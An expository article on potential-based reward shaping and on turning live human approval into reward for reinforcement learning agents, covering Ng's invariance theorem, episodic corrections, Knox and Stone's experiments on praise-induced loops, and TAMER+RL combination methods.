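# Turning live human advice and approval into shaping potentials for reinforcement learning

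## Reward shaping, potentials and signals from a human teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Learning is slow when reward is rare. For example, an agent that earns a point only for leaving a maze gets no useful feedback until it first reaches the exit by chance. One remedy is reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra reward along the way, such as for getting closer to the exit. The extra reward can also come from a person who watches the agent learn and signals approval or disapproval.

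An agent given extra reward learns to maximise the total, and the behaviour with the highest total may not be the one that does the task best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. A designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every situation the agent can be in, and the extra reward is based on changes in that number. Researchers have since tried several ways of turning a live teacher's key presses and remarks into a potential of this kind.

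### The learning problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward that defines the task is called the environment reward, to distinguish it from anything a person adds.

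A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Its quality depends on its return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy could simply take the action with the highest Q in every state, which is the greedy choice. In practice it has to estimate them. One common method is Sarsa, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as follows:

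Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and a′ is the action the agent picks there. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Q-learning, a closely related method, replaces Q(s′,a′) with the highest Q available in s′. Agents using either method usually try a non-greedy action now and then, because otherwise they can't find out that the greedy choice was wrong.

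### What a live teacher can send

Najar and Chetouani's survey classifies the ways a person can help a reinforcement learning agent. It uses "advice" broadly for any teaching signal a person can give without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations. A teacher can give some advice before learning starts, such as a written rule about what to do in a certain kind of state. The meaning of other advice depends on when the teacher gives it.

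Human feedback in the narrow sense is approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done. A correction also concerns a past action, but it specifies what the agent should have done instead. An instruction tells the agent what to do next, as when the teacher says or types "left", or points. Researchers have collected instructions through speech, gestures and sensors that read muscle activity.

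Approval is the easiest of these to confuse with reward, because it often reaches the program as a plain number. TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's approval and acts on the prediction, accepts −1, 0 or 1. GUIDE, a method from 2024, accepts any value from −1 to 1. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a person's evaluation from the reward function only by source, because the evaluation comes from an observer and the reward function belongs to the environment. That works as a definition, but the two kinds of number also behave quite differently in use.

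Environment reward arrives with the transition that produced it, but human feedback arrives late. A person has to see the action, judge it and press a key, and by then an agent that acts several times a second has already taken more actions. The program has to infer which of the last few actions the person meant. Corrections raise the same difficulty, and Najar and Chetouani point out that a program has to apply them to the previous state, not the current one.

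Environment reward can be sparse, sometimes arriving only at the end of an attempt, but it continues for as long as the simulation runs. People give feedback more often, but only while they are watching. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses recordings of 50 people, which it describes as the largest human study of its kind. Each person gave five minutes of feedback on a bowling game and ten minutes on each of two games of searching and hiding, at about two scores a second. The agent does the rest of its learning without them.

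Human feedback is also noisy. A reward function that depends only on the transition returns the same number each time that transition occurs, but people can score the same behaviour differently. Ji and Chen ran short stretches of the agent's play through an image-recognition network, mapped them so that similar stretches were close together, and coloured each point by the score the person had given. In the two searching games, neighbouring points had widely different scores; in bowling the effect was weaker. Ji and Chen attribute this to drift, because people reward an agent early on for trying anything and later expect it to head for the goal. That seems plausible, but the map doesn't show when each score was given, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. They also report that people differ considerably, with some attentive and others barely engaged.

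### The potential and why it cancels

Shaping adds a reward F to the environment reward r at every step, so that the agent learns from r + F while its performance still counts in r alone. Ng and colleagues gave F this form:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the potential of the state the agent leaves, and Φ(s′) is the potential of the state it enters. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who passes through states with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the way to a goal, without discounting. Each stage forward adds 3 to the reward and each stage back subtracts 3, so a cyclist who returns to the starting point gains nothing from the shaping. A flat bonus for every forward stage would instead reward riding in circles, a fault known as a positive cycle.

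The proof consists of writing out the sum. Over three steps, with the discounting that the return applies anyway, the shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took between the two states. If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀).

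So shaping lowers the return of every possible future from state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The expected return falls by that amount too:

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The potential on the right doesn't depend on the action. If two actions in some state are worth 10 and 8, and the state has potential 5, the shaped values are 5 and 3, and the first action is still better by 2. The set of optimal policies is therefore the same with or without shaping, a property called policy invariance. Klassen adds that because the identity holds for any policy, a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

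Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) puts it, no form other than the potential-based one is safe for all possible transition probabilities; someone who knows more about the task, or restricts the shaping signal in other ways, may be able to use another form. Readers sometimes wrongly take the converse to mean that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based.

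The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and an agent with a useless potential can still eventually learn the right policy. The slides suggest that a good potential approximates the return that the best policy would collect from each state. If it matched that return exactly, the best achievable shaped return would be zero from every state, and the agent could tell a good action from a bad one by the average shaped reward of the next step alone. Ng and colleagues built their potentials for a grid world this way. Each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction with a probability of at least 0.8, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

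### Where a run stops

The argument above assumed that the run never ends, which makes the term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappear. In most experiments, an attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, so the term stays in the sum. Its value depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on what the agent did.

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives an environment reward of 100 and has potential 10. The second gives no reward and has potential 1000. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first exit and 1000γ for the second, so the agent prefers the second exit whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always much higher.

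The original theorem seemed to cover such cases because it assumes that an agent that reaches a final state g stays there. In a discounted task, the agent then receives a shaping reward of γΦ(g) − Φ(g) at every later step. Discounted back to the start of the run, these rewards add up to −γᴺΦ(g), which exactly cancels the leftover. A program that halts at the goal omits these rewards, so the leftover remains.

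Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, but this doesn't work because the same lopsided potentials can occur one state earlier. His 2017 solution is to set the potential itself to zero at whatever state the run stops in, including a state where a time limit cuts the run off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. The final step then carries a shaping reward of −Φ(s), where s is the last state before the end, so an agent that has reached a high potential loses all of it when it succeeds. This loss offsets the shaping rewards the agent collected earlier, and the guarantee fails without it.

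The conditions are somewhat stricter for undiscounted tasks. According to Klassen, there must be a final state that the agent can't leave and that yields no further reward. Every policy must be certain to reach this state eventually, and its potential must again be zero.

### Potentials over actions

A potential over states can mark a place as promising, but it has no way to express "push here, don't pull". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the construction to an action potential, which depends on the action as well as the state:

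F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

They called the use of such a potential "look-ahead advice" because the formula needs the next action, a′. The program can compute the shaping reward for a step only after the agent has chosen its action in s′. Sarsa updates only after that choice anyway, so look-ahead advice fits it naturally.

The terms cancel as before, but they leave something different behind:

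Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

The offset now varies with the action, so the greedy choice may no longer be the best one. Suppose that pushing is worth 10 and pulling 8, and that a teacher who knows this gives pushing a potential of 5 and pulling 0. Subtracting the potentials leaves shaped values of 5 for pushing and 8 for pulling. A greedy agent would therefore pull, because the teacher's advice to push lowered the shaped value of pushing.

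The cure is to add the potential back at the moment of choice. The agent keeps learning Q_shaped from the shaped rewards, but it picks the action with the highest

Q_shaped(s,a) + Φ(s,a)

which in the example restores 10 and 8. Early in learning, when the estimates in Q_shaped are close to zero, this sum is mostly Φ, so the agent begins by following the advice. As the estimates settle, the potential cancels out of the sum and the environment reward decides. The correction is part of the method and not an optional refinement. Bahrpeyma, too, makes the soundness of action-dependent advice conditional on its entering the selection of actions.

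### A fixed potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping a Q-learning agent's rewards with a fixed potential over states, Φ(s), has the same effect on learning as adding that potential to its initial Q-values. Suppose one agent starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives shaping rewards, while a second receives none but starts with its Q-values at Φ(s). If both first experience the same transition from s to s′ with reward r, each changes its estimate in proportion to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The last two terms are the shaping reward for the first agent, while for the second they are the discounted value of the next state minus the old estimate. By induction, the agents' updates remain identical over any shared sequence of experiences, so their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s).

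Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. These include the greedy rule and its two usual exploratory variants, ε-greedy (a random action with small probability ε) and softmax (better actions with higher probability). The two agents behave alike under any of these rules. The result extends to Sarsa. The same algebra works for action potentials, so an agent that learns by Sarsa with look-ahead advice, and adds Φ(s,a) back when it chooses an action, matches one whose Q-values started at Φ(s,a).

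This helps explain the guarantee, since a potential acts as a first guess about the values, which experience overwrites. A bad potential can still do harm without changing the goal, because the agent needs time to unlearn it. Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are below the true ones, the time an agent needs just to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. For tasks small enough to keep the Q-values in a table, he recommended dropping the shaping rewards and setting the initial values directly. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying the equivalence to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

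For a live teacher the result is somewhat deflating. Initial values exist before the agent's first step, and the teacher's reactions only come afterwards. A fixed potential can hold what somebody knew in advance and nothing that they say while watching. That calls for a dynamic potential, one that changes while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, define its shaping reward as

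F(s,t,s′,t′) = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The program reads each potential as it stood on arrival, and γ has to be the agent's own discount factor. No choice of initial values can reproduce this, because the starting table can't contain changes that haven't happened yet.

### From judgements to potentials

All of these formulas take the potential Φ as given. A designer can often write one down, as Ng and colleagues did with distances on a grid. A human teacher pressing a key instead gives an opinion of the action they just saw. To state a good potential directly, the teacher would have to estimate how much environment reward still lies ahead, in the right units, for every state the agent might visit.

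Using the teacher's opinion as F loses the guarantee, because step-by-step approval generally can't be written as a difference in potential. Using it as Φ(s,a) keeps the potential-based form but changes the signal's effect. If a teacher approves of every action with a 1 and γ is 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step, a small penalty for behaviour the teacher liked. The approval can then help only through the term the agent adds back when choosing an action, and only for states and actions the teacher has already judged. An intermediate step is needed to turn a few minutes of key presses, which judge single actions late and unevenly, into a potential for every state and action the agent may meet.

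## Trainers who reward loops

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never find such a distant point by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it. At first they gave no penalty for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so it could keep collecting rewards without ever arriving.

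A designer who sees this fault can correct the formula and start again, but a person who trains an agent by pressing keys for praise and punishment can create the same fault gradually, through presses that may each look reasonable.

### A corridor with a trainer

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells: A, B and the goal G. It starts in A, and the environment gives a reward of 10 for reaching G, which ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step towards G and no feedback when the agent steps back. The program adds the trainer's rewards directly to the environment reward.

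An agent that walks straight to the goal receives 1 for the first step and 1 + 10 for the second, which the return discounts once:

1 + 0.99 × 11 ≈ 11.9

An agent that shuttles between A and B receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on without end:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

So the agent that maximises its reward never finishes. The environment's reward for reaching the goal would have to be nearly 49 before finishing became the better choice. If γ were 0.999, shuttling would be worth about 500.

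The trainer could also remove the loop by subtracting 1 for every step away from the goal. Shuttling would then be worth about 0.5, and the agent would finish. So whether loops are a problem in practice depends a good deal on how people use the punishment key.

### Praise and punishment in practice

Knox and Stone (2014) studied this question with real trainers in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They call a positive cycle a "positive circuit". In their experiments, the trainer's key presses are the only source of reward, and they measure the agent's performance by the time it takes to reach a goal they described to the trainer.

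Earlier data suggested that people praise more than they punish. Thomaz and Breazeal found in *Teachable Robots* (2008) that 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Over whole sessions, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone re-examined records from 27 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to solve mountain car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and one gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game praised more than they punished.

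The first experiment reused the 19 mountain-car trainers. TAMER had already fitted a human reward model Ĥ to each person's key presses. Knox and Stone froze these models and let new agents learn from them at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. At γ = 1, the agents ended with the worst possible performance under all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they did so under 18. Under every model, they also collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent repeated roughly the same circuit until the episode hit the step limit. At γ = 1, performance started well and then collapsed, presumably when the agent discovered the circuit.

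Knox and Stone acknowledge a weakness in this design. The 19 people had trained an agent that optimized only for immediate reward, and they might have used the keys differently with one that also optimized for future reward. In the second experiment, each person therefore trained the agent that Knox and Stone then evaluated.

Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds a move. Trainers pressed one of two keys to give feedback of 1 or −1, and several quick presses made a stronger signal. Each person trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until it reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After Knox and Stone removed faulty logs and people who gave almost no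 feedback, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

The agent knew the grid's layout and recalculated every cell's value about 40 times per move, so it behaved almost optimally for whatever its trainer had rewarded so far. Slow learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for a failure.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone give the rates in a chart, and their significance tests are consistent with these counts of trainers with all five arrivals: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Despite the small groups, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). Knox and Stone found no significant difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

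Two thirds of the trainers gave more praise than punishment. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the agents that did. Trainers did adapt to some extent. All ten trainers at γ = 0 praised more than they punished, whereas most of those at 0.99 and above punished more. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

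Because the grid consists of separate cells, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's final reward model for loops exactly. They found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models (83%), including half of those from trainers who mostly punished. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives the share as 66.7% for this experiment, but that looks like a slip, because 66.7% is the share of trainers who mostly praised.

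The seven trainers who avoided rewarding loops all worked with a discount factor of 0.7 or more, so every trainer at γ = 0 rewarded a loop. The agents at γ = 0 apparently still reached the water, because they valued only the next reward and did not add up the rewards around a loop.

### Praise as a message

Praising each forward step and ignoring each backward one is a mistake only if the learner adds up the praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested what people expect a learner to do with praise. People might use reward as reinforcement, expecting the learner to seek as much reward as possible, in which case a careful teacher would avoid rewarding loops. Or they might use it as communication, where a reward means "that was the right action" and the teacher expects the learner to work out the desired behaviour from this feedback.

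Their participants trained a virtual animal, judging isolated actions in one experiment and teaching a learner over time in another. The feedback fitted the communication account better in both. In the three sets of experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues again found a strong bias towards communication.

This helps explain the frog trainers' behavior. Someone who presses a key to mean "correct" has no reason to subtract reward when the agent goes back to repeat a correct step, since the step is just as correct the second time. It also suggests that clearer instructions would only partly solve the problem. A trainer could learn to balance praise and punishment around every possible loop, but that requires keeping track of rewards across the whole task, and Knox and Stone suspect that people would find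 it severely unnatural. The trainers at high discount factors had a strong incentive to learn it, but most failed.

The two lines of evidence don't fully agree. If people used the keys only to comment on single actions, the balance of praise and punishment probably wouldn't change so much with the discount factor. Some of the frog trainers seem to have used punishment to change the learner's behavior once they noticed that praise had no effect. So people probably start by communicating, and resort to something closer to reinforcement when the learner doesn't respond.

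### What a potential does to the loop

In the corridor, a potential can carry the same hint that B is a better place to be than A. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, and let Φ(G) = 0 because the episode ends there. The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then 0.99 for stepping from A to B and −1 for stepping back. The return discounts the second step once, so a lap that starts in A is worth

0.99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0

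The step from B to G carries a shaping reward of −1 on top of the environment's 10, and finishing from A is worth

0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 9.9

This equals its value without shaping, 0.99 × 10. The agent still gets a reward of 0.99 for its first step in the right direction, but it can't gain anything by repeating the step, because it loses that reward on the way back to A.

The same holds for loops of any length. The shaping rewards along a path of n steps add up to γⁿ times the last potential minus the first one, as the previous section showed, and in a loop these belong to the same state s. A lap is therefore worth

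(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the sum is zero for every potential. When γ is below 1, the bracket is slightly negative, so if Φ(s) is positive, the agent loses a little reward on each lap. For example, an agent that starts in B, steps to A and returns loses about 0.02.

If Φ(s) is negative, however, the lap comes out positive, and the loop appears to pay after all. Suppose a state has a potential of −5. A two-step loop from it earns (0.9801 − 1) × (−5), or about 0.1, and the agent can go round again. But discounting shrinks every later lap by the same factor, and the whole infinite series adds up to

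0.0995 / (1 − 0.9801) = 5

which is −Φ(s). An agent that goes from the same state to the goal also collects shaping rewards worth −Φ(s) in total, because the goal has potential zero. It gets the same 5, only over fewer steps. Looping for ever therefore has no advantage over finishing as far as the shaping is concerned, and the environment reward decides between them.

This comparison covers complete runs. If a time limit stops the agent halfway through its laps, the program has to set the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommended, or the totals will differ. The potential also has no effect on loops that the environment itself rewards. If a game gives points for collecting a coin that keeps reappearing, circling the coin may be the best policy for that reward, and shaping does not change that.

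### Nothing to learn without environment reward

The corridor also shows a drawback of the guarantee. Without the environment's reward of 10, the potential alone makes finishing worth 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. Shuttling and standing still in A are also worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three.

The general case follows from the identity Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). If the environment always gives zero reward, Q(s,a) is zero for every action under every policy, so Q_shaped(s,a) is −Φ(s) for every action. Policy invariance still holds but is useless here, because every policy was optimal before shaping and remains so afterwards.

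Making the potential depend on actions doesn't solve this problem. Look-ahead advice makes the agent follow the trainer at first, but eventually its choices depend only on the original action values, which are all zero without environment reward. Any preference that remains comes from unfinished learning.

A potential therefore can't teach a task by itself. It needs an environment reward that distinguishes good behaviour from bad, even if the agent receives that reward only at the goal. Knox and Stone's experiments had no such reward, so converting the key presses into a potential would have removed the loops along with everything else the agent could learn from. A trainer who wants to teach a household robot a new habit also lacks such a reward. Knox and Stone tested two remedies that keep human feedback as a reward.

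### Heavy discounting

One remedy is to lower the discount factor γ, so that the agent gives less weight to later rewards. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, shuttling is worth about 5.3 and finishing 10.9, so the agent finishes. Shuttling becomes worth more than finishing when γ rises above about 0.956. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the rewards it could collect by repeating a loop don't affect its choice.

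Researchers had used low discount factors with human reward for years without remarking on it. Programs that learn from a written reward function rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier projects that learned from human reward, in some cases by asking the researchers, and found 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, as well as 0 for TAMER. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value. Positive circuits are a good explanation for why low values had worked.

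With γ = 0, learning is also simpler because the agent only has to predict the trainer's next reaction. But the agent learns nothing about where its actions lead, so the trainer has to convey the right action in every part of the task.

Knox and Stone tested this with agents from their next experiment, all of which had learned to reach the water. They placed a new obstacle two cells below the goal, across the best route, and gave each agent 100 moves to find another way. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents succeeded. One of 14 succeeded at 0.9, and none did below that. They also started the agents from each of ten cells off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the water from every cell, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Agents at different discount factors may have visited those cells more or less often during training, so the second test isolates the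 effect of the discount factor less well than the first.

Lowering the discount factor γ to keep the agent from looping to collect praise creates another problem when the task has an environment reward, which these experiments didn't include. The same γ applies to both kinds of reward. On a route of 19 moves, a reward of 10 at the goal is worth about 8.3 from the start at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.02 at γ = 0.7, which leaves the agent little incentive to head for the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it works at whatever discount factor the task already has.

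### Removing the end of the episode

Reaching the goal is a kind of punishment, because it ends the episode and the agent receives no more praise. The other remedy, from Knox and Stone, is to make the task continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and keeps collecting reward.

Suppose that stepping into G in the corridor puts the agent back in A, and that there is no environment reward. An agent that keeps walking to the goal earns the trainer's 1 on every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Shuttling earns 1 on every other step and is worth about 50.3. The trainer's praise is therefore enough to teach the task, which no potential could have done. General friendliness also does less damage here, because adding the same positive constant to every reward leaves the best policy of a continuing task unchanged, whereas in an episodic task it favours policies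 that delay the end.

Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment in this form with 107 trainers, between 20 and 23 for each of the same five discount factors. Success no longer fell as γ rose towards 1. The agent reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9 and for 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99, the highest rate. It did so for 12 of 23 at γ = 1, but a discount factor of 1 makes little sense in a task that never ends. At 0.9 and below, agents that received a higher share of praise were now more successful, as one would expect. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

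It depended on an agent that could recalculate the value of all 30 cells many times per move, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that repeatedly simulates up to 40 steps ahead from the agent's position, so nearby cells get most of the updates. With γ at 0.99 and the task still continuing, the median agent needed 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the full planner. Far fewer agents reached it ten times (p = 0.0001).

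Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again responsible. All values start at zero, and mostly positive feedback raises the values of the cells the agent has visited. The agent then rates familiar cells above unfamiliar ones and stays near them, so the trainer never gets a chance to praise anything closer to the goal. In maps of the learned values, cells far from the agent's path had often received no update, which supports this explanation. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but an agent that tries everything seems to ignore its trainer. Knox and Stone left a milder version of the idea for later work. The problem matters because Sarsa and Q-learning also concentrate their updates on states near the agent.

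With the local planner, the continuing version was no better overall than the episodic one. Fewer of its agents relapsed after a perfect run to the water (4 of 11, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version), but that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The advantage was clearer in mountain car. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing and reused the 19 frozen models, performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. Performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7.

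A last experiment added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water and also ended the episode. In the plain grid, trainers can get the agent to hurry to the end by punishing everything it does. With a pit nearby, the same punishment would drive the agent into the pit. Knox and Stone tested all four combinations of planner and task type with 59 trainers at γ = 0.99. The full planner did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times).

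In the episodic version, the local planner beat the full planner on the same measure (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think it did better because it was worse at finding the loops its trainers had rewarded. A design that adds raw approval to an agent's reward may therefore seem to work with a weak learner but fail when a stronger one replaces it.

Their advice is to use short-sighted learning for present applications and to treat far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research problem.

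## Eight ways to combine a model of approval with environment reward

TAMER optimizes only for the trainer's immediate approval, which protects it from positive circuits. But it doesn't use environment reward, even in tasks that provide it. Knox and Stone therefore tested eight ways of combining TAMER's model of the trainer with an agent that learns from environment reward, including one that turned the model into a potential.

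### From key presses to a model of the trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, which stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". An agent that learns from environment reward has to work out which of its many past actions led to a reward. A human trainer removes most of this work, because a person who sees an action usually has some idea of where it leads and can judge it straight away. TAMER therefore treats feedback as a label on a recent action, and the agent learns to predict how much approval the trainer will give for an action in a given state, which is an ordinary prediction problem.

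The trainer has one key for approval and one for disapproval. In Tetris the agent places less than one piece a second, so a key press can count towards the last placement. In mountain car it acts about every 0.15 seconds, so several actions pass before anyone can react. TAMER assumes that each press refers to one action and divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one.

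For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer presses a key between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action being judged, with every delay in that range equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a time step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to, so it gets no credit. The step before it covers the period from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds ago. Only 0.1 seconds of that step fall inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the window and get 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1.

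The program then fits the human reward model Ĥ. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers, the features f, and predicts feedback by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

Ĥ(s,a) = w · f(s,a)

When the trainer gives feedback h, the program averages the features of the recent steps, using the credits c₁, c₂ and so on:

f̄ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

It then corrects the weights:

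w ← w + α [ h − w · f̄ ] f̄

The term in brackets is the difference between the feedback the trainer gave and the feedback the model predicted. The rule resembles Sarsa's, but it has no term for future value. In mountain car, the features are overlapping bell-shaped curves spread over the car's position and speed, so one press also changes the predictions for similar situations. If the trainer presses nothing, the program doesn't change the weights, since the trainer may just have stopped watching.

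In each state the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. It doesn't explore at random, because the trainer's punishments lower the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one. This works even if the predictions are far from the trainer's true opinions, provided they rank the actions within each state correctly.

Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone could get Sarsa(λ), an extension of Sarsa, to clear only about 30 lines, after hundreds of games. In mountain car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five episodes, after which the Sarsa(λ) agent caught up. But TAMER's peak performance was fairly low. The best Tetris programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, though they needed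 thousands of games. Human feedback sped up early learning, but environment reward seemed the better guide for later improvement.

### Eight uses for one model

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both benefits with a combination they call TAMER+RL. They first trained Ĥ, then kept it fixed while a Sarsa(λ) agent learned mountain car from environment reward. Sarsa(λ) applies each correction to the latest action and, more weakly, to the actions shortly before it. The agent could accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and it received a reward of −1 for every step until the car reached the hilltop.

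Knox and Stone chose two of the 19 trainers' models: one whose performance was near the middle and the one that performed best. Both models' predictions lay between −1 and 1. The eight methods differ in where they use Ĥ in the learning program.

| Method | What the program does with Ĥ | How its influence changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a weighted Ĥ to the environment reward | The weight falls by 2% after each episode |
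| 2 | Adds Ĥ to the features from which the agent estimates Q | The agent learns how much to use it |
| 3 | Trains Q to match a multiple of Ĥ before learning starts | Experience overwrites it |
| 4 (Q augmentation) | Adds a multiple of Ĥ to Q wherever the program uses Q | The multiple stays constant |
| 5 | Offers an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | The agent learns the value of this action |
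| 6 (action biasing) | Adds a weighted Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action | The weight falls by 2% after each episode |
| 7 (control sharing) | Takes TAMER's choice with probability p | p starts at 1 and falls by 2% after each episode |
| 8 | Turns Ĥ into a potential over states and rewards its change | The multiplier stays constant |

Method 1 is the closest to what earlier researchers had done. Thomaz and Breazeal had added a person's feedback directly to the reward of an agent in a virtual kitchen. Knox and Stone added the model's prediction, which is available at every step whether or not anyone is pressing a key:

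R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)

Only the shrinking weight stops this from changing the task permanently. Suppose the weight starts at 10 and Ĥ averages 0.5 around some loop on the hillside. Each step of the loop earns an average of −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent gets more reward by delaying the finish. After 80 episodes the bonus has fallen just below 1, which makes the average reward per step negative, but by then the agent may have learned bad habits.

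Action biasing leaves the reward alone. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)

and then updates Q from the environment reward as usual. Suppose the agent estimates accelerating left at −110 and right at −112, while Ĥ predicts feedback of −0.2 for left and 0.6 for right. With a weight of 10 the sums are −112 and −106, so the agent goes right. It finds out what going right leads to and corrects its estimate. If right still looks worse by 2 after the weight has dropped below 2.5, which takes 69 episodes, the agent switches to left. Ĥ therefore affects what the agent tries, but it never enters the reward from which the agent learns.

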